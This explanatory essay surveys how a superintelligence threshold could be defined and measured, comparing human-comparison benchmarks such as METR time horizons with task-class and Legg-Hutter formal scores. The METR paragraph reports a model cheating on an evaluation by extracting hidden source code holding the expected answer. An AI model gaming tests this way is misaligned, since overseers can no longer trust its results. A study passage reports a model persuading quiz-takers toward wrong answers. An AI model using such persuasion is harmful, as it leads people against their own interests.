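# How to define and measure a threshold for superintelligence: classes of problems or comparison with people

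## What a superintelligence threshold has to specify

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human. The word now nearly always refers to machines, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means an AI far above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks, though authors set the level differently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that people define AGI differently because they hold different social goals, and that similar disputes affect the word "superintelligence".

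A superintelligence threshold is a stated level of performance, under stated conditions, at which a system counts as superintelligent. No standard threshold exists, so anyone who needs one to settle a forecast or trigger a legal duty has to write it. The well-known definitions of superintelligence help less than one might expect.

### Good's definition and Bostrom's

The mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The definition most people quote today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*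 (2014), which uses the term for a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Good and Bostrom both compare the machine with people. Good's "any man however clever" sets the standard at the best individual in each field, while Bostrom's "humans" could mean the average adult, the leading expert or a whole profession. Bostrom also allows exceptions, which Good does not, but doesn't say how many. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates Bostrom's definition with an imaginary system that exceeds the human level in all but three of 20 domains. The definition doesn't specify whether all but six would be enough, or how to divide intellectual life into domains. Someone who counts mathematics as one domain and someone who counts algebra, geometry and number theory separately could therefore disagree about whether the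 same machine qualifies.

Good's definition has a worse problem if taken literally. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates it as requiring a machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain. But a careful adult never loses at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can far surpass that adult at it. If tic-tac-toe counts as an intellectual domain, no ultraintelligent machine can exist. The same problem arises in any task with little headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, avoids this by requiring that in each domain the machine either beat all humans by a significant margin or be optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

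A threshold must also specify whether the machine needs skill or the ability to acquire it. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler pointed out that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. People have both abilities, but AI systems often have only one. A developer can release a system as fixed software that performs superbly and learns nothing further, while another system might start out ignorant and master any profession in a week. Good and Bostrom both defined superintelligence by adult performance, and neither definition contains a rule for comparing these two systems.

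Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no single human level to compare AI with, because people differ enormously at any given kind of work. It adds that AI will probably be far beyond people at some tasks while still below them at others, a pattern known as a jagged profile. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which sets its bar for ASI at the performance of large groups of human experts, notes that the human level also changes, because better tools and education make people more capable. At the extreme, people could build a superintelligence and use it to match any machine on any task. A threshold that compares machines with people therefore has to specify what equipment the people may use, and from what year.

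### Two kinds of criterion

A human-comparison criterion sets the threshold by the performance of specified people or groups. A task-class criterion instead requires a system to solve a specified class of problems at a specified difficulty, regardless of what people can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took an early step toward a task-class criterion in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they defined intelligence, without reference to people, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

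Computers have met both kinds of criterion in checkers. In 1994, as Bostrom recounts, Chinook became the first program to win an official world championship in a game of skill. It took the title because the human champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six drawn games, so the match did not settle which of the two was stronger. Jonathan Schaeffer's team later solved the game by combining search with a database of 39 trillion endgame positions, which produced a program that always makes the best possible move. The solution shows that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Even a clear win in 1994 would have placed Chinook above only the players of its day, whereas no future player can improve on the solution.

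Because "superintelligence" means intelligence above the human level, people are a natural standard for measuring it, and a result against them is easy to understand. But they can also be a poor standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. If that is right, a machine's victory over Carlsen is better evidence of human limits than of the machine's ability. The paper also names "optimization under constraints" as an area where people are weak and correct answers matter.

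A threshold that doesn't compare a system with people needs another way to measure how hard a problem is. A difficulty parameter is a measurable property of a problem, such as its number of constraints, that a tester can raise to make the problem harder. Bostrom gives the example of a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference. A program that looks for a five-line proof by trying every combination has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations to check. For a 50-line proof it has 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for the fastest supercomputer. Proof length is easy to measure, but it measures difficulty only for that method. A program that exploits the structure of the problem may find some 50-line proofs quickly, so a tester who relies on a parameter must check that raising it still makes the problem harder for good methods.

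Proposals and tests that leave people out tend to isolate one of three features:

- **Many interacting constraints.** A solution must obey many rules at once, and a change that satisfies one rule can break another. Timetables are the everyday case.
- **Several objectives in conflict.** No solution is best on every count, so the solver has to find the best available compromises, for instance between the cost of a bridge and its strength.
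- **Unknown environments.** The solver starts without the rules of its surroundings and must work them out from a small number of observations and actions.

A real problem can have all of these features. Each suggests something for a tester to vary and something to measure.

### The parts of a usable threshold

Two evaluators who separately apply a threshold to the same system should reach the same verdict, whichever criterion the threshold uses. For this to happen, the definition has to specify eight things: the purpose of the threshold, the set of tasks, the scoring rule, the required level, the resource budget, the breadth, the reliability, and who decides.

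A threshold should specify its purpose first, because the purpose governs the other choices. The essay *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a hypothetical machine that is far better than people at everything except fine cooking. The machine fails Good's definition, but it could cure cancer or conquer the earth. The essay is about whether an AI could outwit people whose goals conflict with its own, and cooking is irrelevant to that. Good's argument also requires less breadth than his definition, since a machine that far surpassed people at designing machines could start the intelligence explosion he described even if it wrote terrible poetry. A threshold meant to warn of danger would list different tasks from one meant to recognise scientific usefulness.

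A threshold also has to specify breadth. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses the word "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in one or a few domains, and its examples include a pocket calculator. Any threshold based on a single narrow task will admit savants. An author who wants that should call the result something other than superintelligence.

A scoring rule turns a performance into a number or a ranking. In chess, the result of the game does this. Scoring is harder when one side's gain is not the other's loss, as in a negotiation that can benefit both parties. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that the meaning of "superhuman" is not always clear in such settings, and relies on human experts to judge whether a machine's strategy is below average. Expert judgement is a legitimate scoring rule, but it makes the choice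 of experts part of the threshold. The required level is the score that counts as a pass. It has to be set separately, and the phrase "far surpass" does not specify it.

The resource budget covers the time, computation, money, data and tools that a system may use. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes human intelligence as a response to limited time, computation and communication, and notes that developers commonly give AI systems experience equivalent to many human lifetimes. Without a budget, a comparison with people may show only that one side had more resources. A task-class criterion needs a budget too, because exhaustive search will eventually solve any problem with a finite list of candidate answers.

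Reliability is how often the system must succeed. Arbital's scale has a level called "weakly superhuman" for a machine that beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, which are two different standards of reliability. A system that succeeds on 95% of cases has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 cases without a failure, if its failures are independent.

Finally, a threshold has to specify who picks the tasks, runs the tests and announces the result. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn against treating such choices as purely technical, because deciding which abilities matter is partly a political and ethical decision. They also observe that vague goals make claims hard to refute. A developer that writes a loose threshold and judges its own system against it is very unlikely to conclude that the system failed.

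### A worked example: hospital staff scheduling

Keep the Future Human includes staff scheduling among the research hospital jobs that a fully realised AGI could do as well as the top specialists. The task is to assign nurses to shifts so that every ward is covered and nobody works an illegal pattern of hours. The threshold for this task could be written as "beats the best human planners" or as "within 1% of the proven optimum for 500 nurses and 40 rules in one hour". The two wordings compare as follows, part by part.

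| Part | "Beats the best human planners" | "Within 1% of the proven optimum for 500 nurses and 40 rules in one hour" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Missing | Missing |
| Set of tasks | Staff scheduling, of any size and with any rules | Size and number of rules fixed; the rules themselves and the length of the roster open |
| Scoring rule | Open: cost, fairness or the nurses' own ratings | Distance from the optimum; the quantity to optimise open |
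| Required level | Better than the best planners; which planners, and by how much, open | 1% |
| Resource budget | Missing for both sides | One hour; hardware, money and software tools open |
| Breadth | One job | One job |
| Reliability | Missing | Missing |
| Who decides | Missing | Missing, though others can check the arithmetic |

The more exact wording still leaves out important details. For example, the phrase "500 nurses and 40 rules" doesn't include the length of the roster. If each nurse can have an early shift, late shift, night shift or day off each day, a one-week roster has 4³⁵⁰⁰ possible forms before any rules apply, a number with about 2,100 digits. A four-week roster has 4¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, a number with about 8,400 digits.

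The two wordings can also give opposite results. If cost is the quantity to minimise, the 1% condition is (C − C*) / C* ≤ 0.01, where C is the cost of the system's roster and C* is the lowest possible cost. Suppose two hospitals each have 500 nurses, 40 rules and a lowest possible cost of $1,000,000 a month. In the first, the rules constantly conflict. The best planner's roster costs $1,080,000 and the AI's costs $1,050,000, so the AI beats the planner but fails the 1% test, because its cost is 5% above the minimum. In the second, the rules rarely conflict, and the planner's roster costs $1,004,000 while the AI's costs $1,006,000. The AI loses to the planner but passes the 1% test. The planner leaves $80,000 of headroom in the first hospital and $4,000 in the second, although both have the same number of rules.

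For a large roster, nobody may have proved what C* is, so there may be no "proven optimum" to compare with. Mathematicians can often still prove a lower bound L, a cost that no roster can go below. If C is within 1% of L, this confirms a pass, because C* is at least as large as L and C is therefore also within 1% of C*. A larger gap between C and L doesn't confirm a failure, because C* may be well above L.

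A system could also pass the 1% test without being broadly intelligent. Bostrom lists scheduling among the successes of narrow software. The US military used a logistics planning tool called DART in the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody considered DART a superintelligence, but DARPA, the military's research agency, claims that it alone more than repaid thirty years of investment in AI.

### Feasible, consistent, assessable

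Goldfeder and colleagues propose three tests for a definition. It must be feasible, so that theory does not rule out the goal; internally consistent, so that a definition that claims generality is general; and assessable, with a clear measure of progress. In their view, nearly all existing definitions of AGI fail. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. Definitions based on the breadth of human abilities are inconsistent because those abilities are specialised. OpenAI's criterion of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" is not assessable because the list of tasks keeps growing.

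Whether human intelligence counts as broad depends on whether one accounts for practical limits, which is disputed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argues that human brains are extremely general, in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that under real limits people can handle only a very small fraction of possible problems. One can apply the consistency test without settling this dispute, by checking whether a threshold's name fits what it requires. The hospital criterion is feasible, and it can be assessed once someone supplies the rules and a bound. It is inconsistent only if its author calls a pass "superintelligence". Good's definition, read literally, is not feasible because no machine can surpass a person who already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. Bostrom's definition avoids that problem because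 the word "virtually" allows exceptions, but nobody can assess it without a list of domains and a margin.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose their own candidate, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which describes a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human range that have utility. They measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This provides a scoring rule, but they set no speed that would count as a pass. They also leave "utility" undefined, so two evaluators could disagree about which tasks to test.

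## Setting the line by comparison with people

Anyone who measures machines against people, as Good and Bostrom did, has to specify which people, how many, how long they may work, what equipment they may use and by how much the machine must beat them. Published proposals differ widely on these points. One requires a machine to outperform every individual, and another, all of humanity working together for a year.

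### Which people

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades systems by the percentile they reach among adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a tester would compare a system's English writing only with the writing of people fluent in English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system, the top grade, outperforms everyone, and one that does so across a wide range of tasks counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

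Samples of ordinary size are enough for the lower grades but not for the top one. If a machine beats all n people in a random sample, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of the population could beat it. Beating all 300 people in a sample puts that share below 1%, which supports the grade of Virtuoso. Beating all 3,000 puts it below 0.1%, but in a profession with a million members, up to 1,000 people could still be better than the machine. Exceptional people are too rare for random sampling to find, so the tester has to seek them out. Ratings identify the strongest chess players, but nobody has a comparable list of the world's ten best hospital managers, and those managers might not be able to spare a week for a test.

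### How many people, and for how long

In the 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed grading AI systems by human working time. On Ngo's scale, a "one-hour AGI" beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have an hour per task. A second number gives the size of the group the machine must beat. Ngo placed superintelligence at roughly one year and eight billion people.

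DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) sets the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The system should also take less time than the experts, perhaps a tenth as long or less. The paper compares a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 expert-years, and the system would have about one year to do better.

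The same paper places AGI at about the level of the median individual, which leaves a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. A system that matched human experts in a broad set of fields but surpassed them in none would fall in that gap. The paper acknowledges that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but doesn't give it a separate grade.

One person can outperform a large group. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by defining the human standard as the best result that people could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a group of the ideal size. They also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A test that uses their threshold therefore needs to limit the resources of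 both the people and the machine, because the same model could pass with a million copies but fail with a thousand.

### What equipment they may use

Because people's tools keep improving, a system could pass an undated threshold in 2027 and fail it in 2030 without having changed. Fixing the experts' equipment at 2010 prevents this. It also stops the experts from building a superintelligence to do the task for them. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years of work starting from 2010 would not be enough to build one. AI researchers' failure to do so between 2010 and 2020 supports this judgment.

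The fixed date makes the test harder to run, because a tester can take away a biologist's computer but not what the biologist has learned from research published since 2010. If people use today's tools instead, the human side already includes a good deal of AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. A threshold defined only as "better than expert researchers" leaves open whether the researchers keep that help, which could decide the result.

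Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. A system that solves 70 of 100 engineering problems alone and 85 with a human team would not qualify, even if the team could solve only 20 without it, because the people still improve the result.

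The paper rejects this definition because it sets a higher bar than the main one, possibly much higher if people can keep extending their own abilities with AI. The paper also argues that the definition could lead people to conclude, mistakenly, that a powerful ASI would make humans obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work to such a system, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

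The definition also has a practical weakness, because people may add nothing even to a system that is not superintelligent. A person adds nothing to a pocket calculator doing long division, so the calculator passes at that task. A system also passes if its harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act, prevents the human team from correcting the system's mistakes. A tester would have to rule out both cases before treating a human contribution of zero as a sign of superintelligence.

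### How large the lead must be

A percentile gives a rank and says nothing about distance. A machine that barely beats the best person alive has the same percentile as one that beats that person every time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, uses the phrase "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The project's fuller definition turns "much better" into a multiple. The gap between the machine and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional:

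S − B ≥ 2(B − M)

Here S is the machine's score, B is the score of the best humans and M is the score of the median professional. Suppose the median chess professional has a rating of 2,500 and the best player has 2,850. Then B − M is 350 points, so S must be at least 2,850 + 2 × 350 = 3,550. Under the standard rating formula, the best human would score fewer than two points on average in 100 games against that machine.

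The rule only works on a scale where differences have a consistent meaning. Suppose the median professional finishes a job in ten hours and the best one in five. If the tester subtracts times, the gap is five hours, and the machine has to beat the best person by twice that. This is impossible, because the best person takes only five hours. If the tester uses ratios, the best person is twice as fast as the median. Doubling that gap on a logarithmic scale means the machine has to be four times as fast as the best person and finish in an hour and a quarter. Anyone who uses this definition has to choose a scale for every task, and the choice can make the threshold easy, hard or impossible to reach.

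Another approach asks whether the lead is statistically reliable. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, borrows the idea of a ladder from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they command. The top rung is superintelligence. To reach it, a system has to beat teams of human experts, or the best automated systems, in every family of tasks under the same constraints. The margin for one family is

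m = d / (s / √n)

where d is the system's mean lead on tasks scored from 0 to 1, s is the standard deviation of its lead from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests a pass mark of 2.

With a standard deviation of 0.15, a system that leads by 0.08 on 25 tasks has a margin of 0.08 / (0.15 / 5) = 2.67 and passes. A lead of only 0.015 on 400 tasks also passes, with a margin of 0.015 / (0.15 / 20) = 2.0, as would a lead of 0.003 on 10,000 tasks. The formula tests whether a lead is real, not its size, so a developer whose system has a tiny but consistent lead can pass by adding tasks.

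An author can fix this by choosing a minimum lead and subtracting it from the measured lead before calculating the margin. With a minimum of 0.05, the 0.08 lead on 25 tasks has a margin of only 1.0. On 100 tasks, the same lead has a margin of 2.0 and passes. The 0.015 lead is below the minimum, so it fails no matter how many tasks the tester adds.

Requiring a pass in every family is also demanding, because a system can fail one by chance. If there are 20 families and the system's true margin is 4 in each, twice the pass mark, it has about a 98% chance of passing any one family, but only about a 63% chance of passing all 20 if the results are independent. Chojecki also states a rule that 95% of families must pass, but acknowledges that the stricter rule makes it redundant. A single family in which the experts already score 1 would prevent any machine from qualifying, as tic-tac-toe does under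 Good's definition.

The top level of Chojecki's scale also requires, among other things, high scores for coordination and economic output, a steady rate of innovation, and self-improvement that generally doesn't slow down. A system that outperformed every expert team but never improved itself would not reach this level. This makes the scale more useful for detecting an intelligence explosion than for deciding whether a fixed piece of software is superintelligent.

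| Proposal | People | Number and working time | Equipment | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Adults with the relevant skill | Individuals; time open | Open | Any lead over all of them |
| Ngo | Humanity | Eight billion for one year | No fixed date | Any |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans and the median professional | Individuals; time open | Open | Twice the gap between the two |
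| Genewein and colleagues | Coordinated experts | Tens of thousands for ten years | Technology of 2010 | Reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time |
| Chojecki | Vetted expert teams, or the best automated systems | Open | The same as the machine's | Statistically reliable, of any size |

### Human working time as a unit of measurement

The research nonprofit METR has the most developed set of measurements comparing AI with people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. An agent has a 50% horizon of two hours if METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work, and the agent may finish these tasks much faster than the expert.

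Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method and credited the idea of using human time to Ngo. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where it has no reliable ones. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each agent, the researchers fit the curve

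p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. If the curve kept that shape, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of eight hours, a 95% horizon of about 80 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. The 95% and 99% figures are extrapolations, because the researchers had too few tasks to measure such high reliability with confidence. A threshold that gives a horizon is ambiguous unless it also gives a reliability, since this one agent's horizon could be anywhere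 from 12 minutes to 40 hours. A 50% success rate is also a stricter standard than it sounds, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks.

METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), covers public models, and its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one human working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original study found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

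The update also covers work that a computer can't mark automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a week-long horizon on tasks with clear answers and still perform worse than people on tasks that call for judgement.

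Long horizons are hard to measure because the tester needs some tasks that the system can't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the November update introduced much longer ones. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

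The scoring rule can matter even more than the tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. With a threshold of 40 hours, the model would have failed if cheating counted as failure and passed if it counted as success, based on the same runs.

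A task's length in human hours depends on who is timed. METR's timed experts have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task without knowing the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the people who maintain METR's own code, on a small set of real repairs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A task that counts as 40 hours of work for a contractor might therefore count as two to eight hours for a maintainer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic. The first objection undermines any claim that a model has reached "the human level", though two models can still be compared using the same people's times.

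OpenAI's own results support the second objection. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, at a time when the leading models could do a week's work on METR's suite. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters who extend METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The two sets of tasks differ in more than realism, so the gap doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks badly. But OpenAI's figures are more useful for judging whether AI can replace a research team.

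### Groups that nobody can assemble

A tester can still pay someone to do the task when the horizon is one week, but not when it is ten years. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from one working week to ten working years in under three years, far less time than a person would need to finish a single task of that length. Beyond a certain point, testers would have to estimate human performance, and their estimates may differ.

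DeepMind's bar for superintelligence is set by comparison with a group of 30,000 people working for ten years. At 2,000 hours a year and $150 an hour, the rate METR has used to price skilled research work, the group would cost $90 billion. That would pay for one attempt at one problem, whereas the definition covers virtually every field of human activity. DeepMind calls the group hypothetical and offers the figures to give the idea "a bit more flavor". Using the definition as a practical test would require a substitute for the group.

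Historical records can provide a human baseline. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% of speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026.

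METR calls the result an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent produce the same improvement. Below that budget the agent produces more improvement than people would, and above it less. The six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and newer ones may do better. The method's strengths are that it uses a real group's record and counts human labour, computing and AI fees in one currency. Its weakness is the human cost estimate, which METR describes as very uncertain. The method also works only where a group has left a detailed record, and few fields have one as tidy as the speedrun's.

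### Tasks with little headroom

A lack of headroom may be a problem well beyond tic-tac-toe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that people are already near the ceiling in two abilities central to many hopes and fears about AI: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the remaining error in both comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially people working in teams with simple tools.

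If they are right, no machine could meet a threshold that requires a large lead in both. Arbital's alternative, optimal performance, would still work in principle, but the tester would need to know what optimal performance is.

The prediction about persuasion has not held up well. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested it almost directly in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards either a right or a wrong answer. Some persuaders were people with a cash incentive to succeed, and others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now long out of date. The model was more successful in both directions, so those people had not reached the limit of persuasive ability. When the model argued for wrong answers, the quiz-takers became less accurate and earned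 less, which means it had persuaded them to act against their own interests.

Forecasting has a ceiling that a tester can calculate in simple cases. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event really has a chance p on the available evidence and the forecaster gives q, the expected score is

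p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

For events with a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, which gets an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 (lower is better). A person who says 60% averages 0.22. A machine can therefore improve on this person by at most 0.01, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI has little room to outperform trained people at forecasting.

But the first term depends on the evidence. Suppose a machine reads ten thousand documents that no person has time to read, and discovers that three quarters of these events have a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance. The overall rate is still 70%, but a forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart scores 0.09 on average, because some of the apparent chance was due to missing information. Whether people are near the ceiling at forecasting therefore depends on the resource budget, and a tester who gives both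 sides the same short briefing may remove the headroom that a machine would use in practice.

Where the best possible score, O, is known, a tester can measure the share of the remaining gap that a machine closes as (S − B) / (O − B). For costs, the tester divides the machine's saving by the largest possible saving. At the first hospital in the scheduling example, the planner's roster cost $80,000 a month more than the minimum and the AI saved $30,000 of that, so it closed 37.5% of the gap. Chojecki uses a similar calculation to measure how much a system gains from having several agents work together. Measuring the share of the gap prevents a tester from dismissing a small lead where only a small lead is possible. It can also exaggerate trivial differences, since a machine that saves the last $10 of waste from an almost perfect roster closes 100% of the gap.

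### Why people remain a useful standard

A human comparison lets readers understand a result without knowing the test. Kwa and colleagues chose working time partly because ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and offer no common scale for models of very different ability. On their measure, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On any single test, accuracy would probably have been near zero for GPT-2 or near 100% for o3. Uncertainty of a factor of two, or even five, is tolerable on a scale that covers such a range, but less so when a legal duty begins at exactly 40 hours.

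An employer's standards for its staff can also serve as a threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A manager can act on that finding more easily than on an index score, although an employer with lower standards might have passed some of the models.

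The other argument for a human standard is that many consequences of AI depend on how it compares with people. Whether an AI can break into a hospital's computers depends on whether it is better than the people defending them. If the defenders are weak, an attack can succeed even if it is far from the best possible one. A company deciding whether to replace its analysts needs to know whether the AI does the work better or more cheaply than they do.

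A moving baseline is an advantage when the threshold is meant to warn of danger. Hospital staff, for example, will defend their network with the tools available at the time, including AI, so the test should give the human side those tools and update them. If the defenders' tools improve faster than the attacker does, the danger falls, and the verdict should change too. A threshold meant to compare systems from different years has to keep those tools fixed, so an author who wants both kinds of threshold has to run two tests.

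## Scoring a system over all computable tasks

A tester who can't assemble enough people for a comparison could instead measure how well a machine does at every task a computer can set. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and argued that a broader measure is difficult to imagine. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it defines a best possible machine, which no comparison with people can do.

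### The Legg-Hutter score

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the coins, and wins a dollar if it guessed right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this format, because the tester can attach the reward to whatever counts as success.

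The score covers every environment that a computer program can simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it. A list of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with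 11 bits has 1/2,048.

Legg and Hutter favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their score to reward the same preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

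The objection matters in practice because the tasks people care about are rarely simple. An environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻³⁰², and 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of text, far too little to describe a hospital. A system could therefore go from useless to perfect at running one particular hospital without any visible change in its score. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent can score very highly only if it learns well in general, and that such an agent should also do reasonably well in many complex environments.

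The formula gives low scores to systems that excel in only one domain. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Deep Blue is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in the rest. The basic learner scores higher because it picks up obvious patterns in almost every environment. A threshold based on this score would therefore require breadth without anyone having to list domains.

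An environment's Kolmogorov complexity does not measure its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a highly complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result. They suggest that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex, but the K in their formula measures the complexity of the environment.

### The highest possible score

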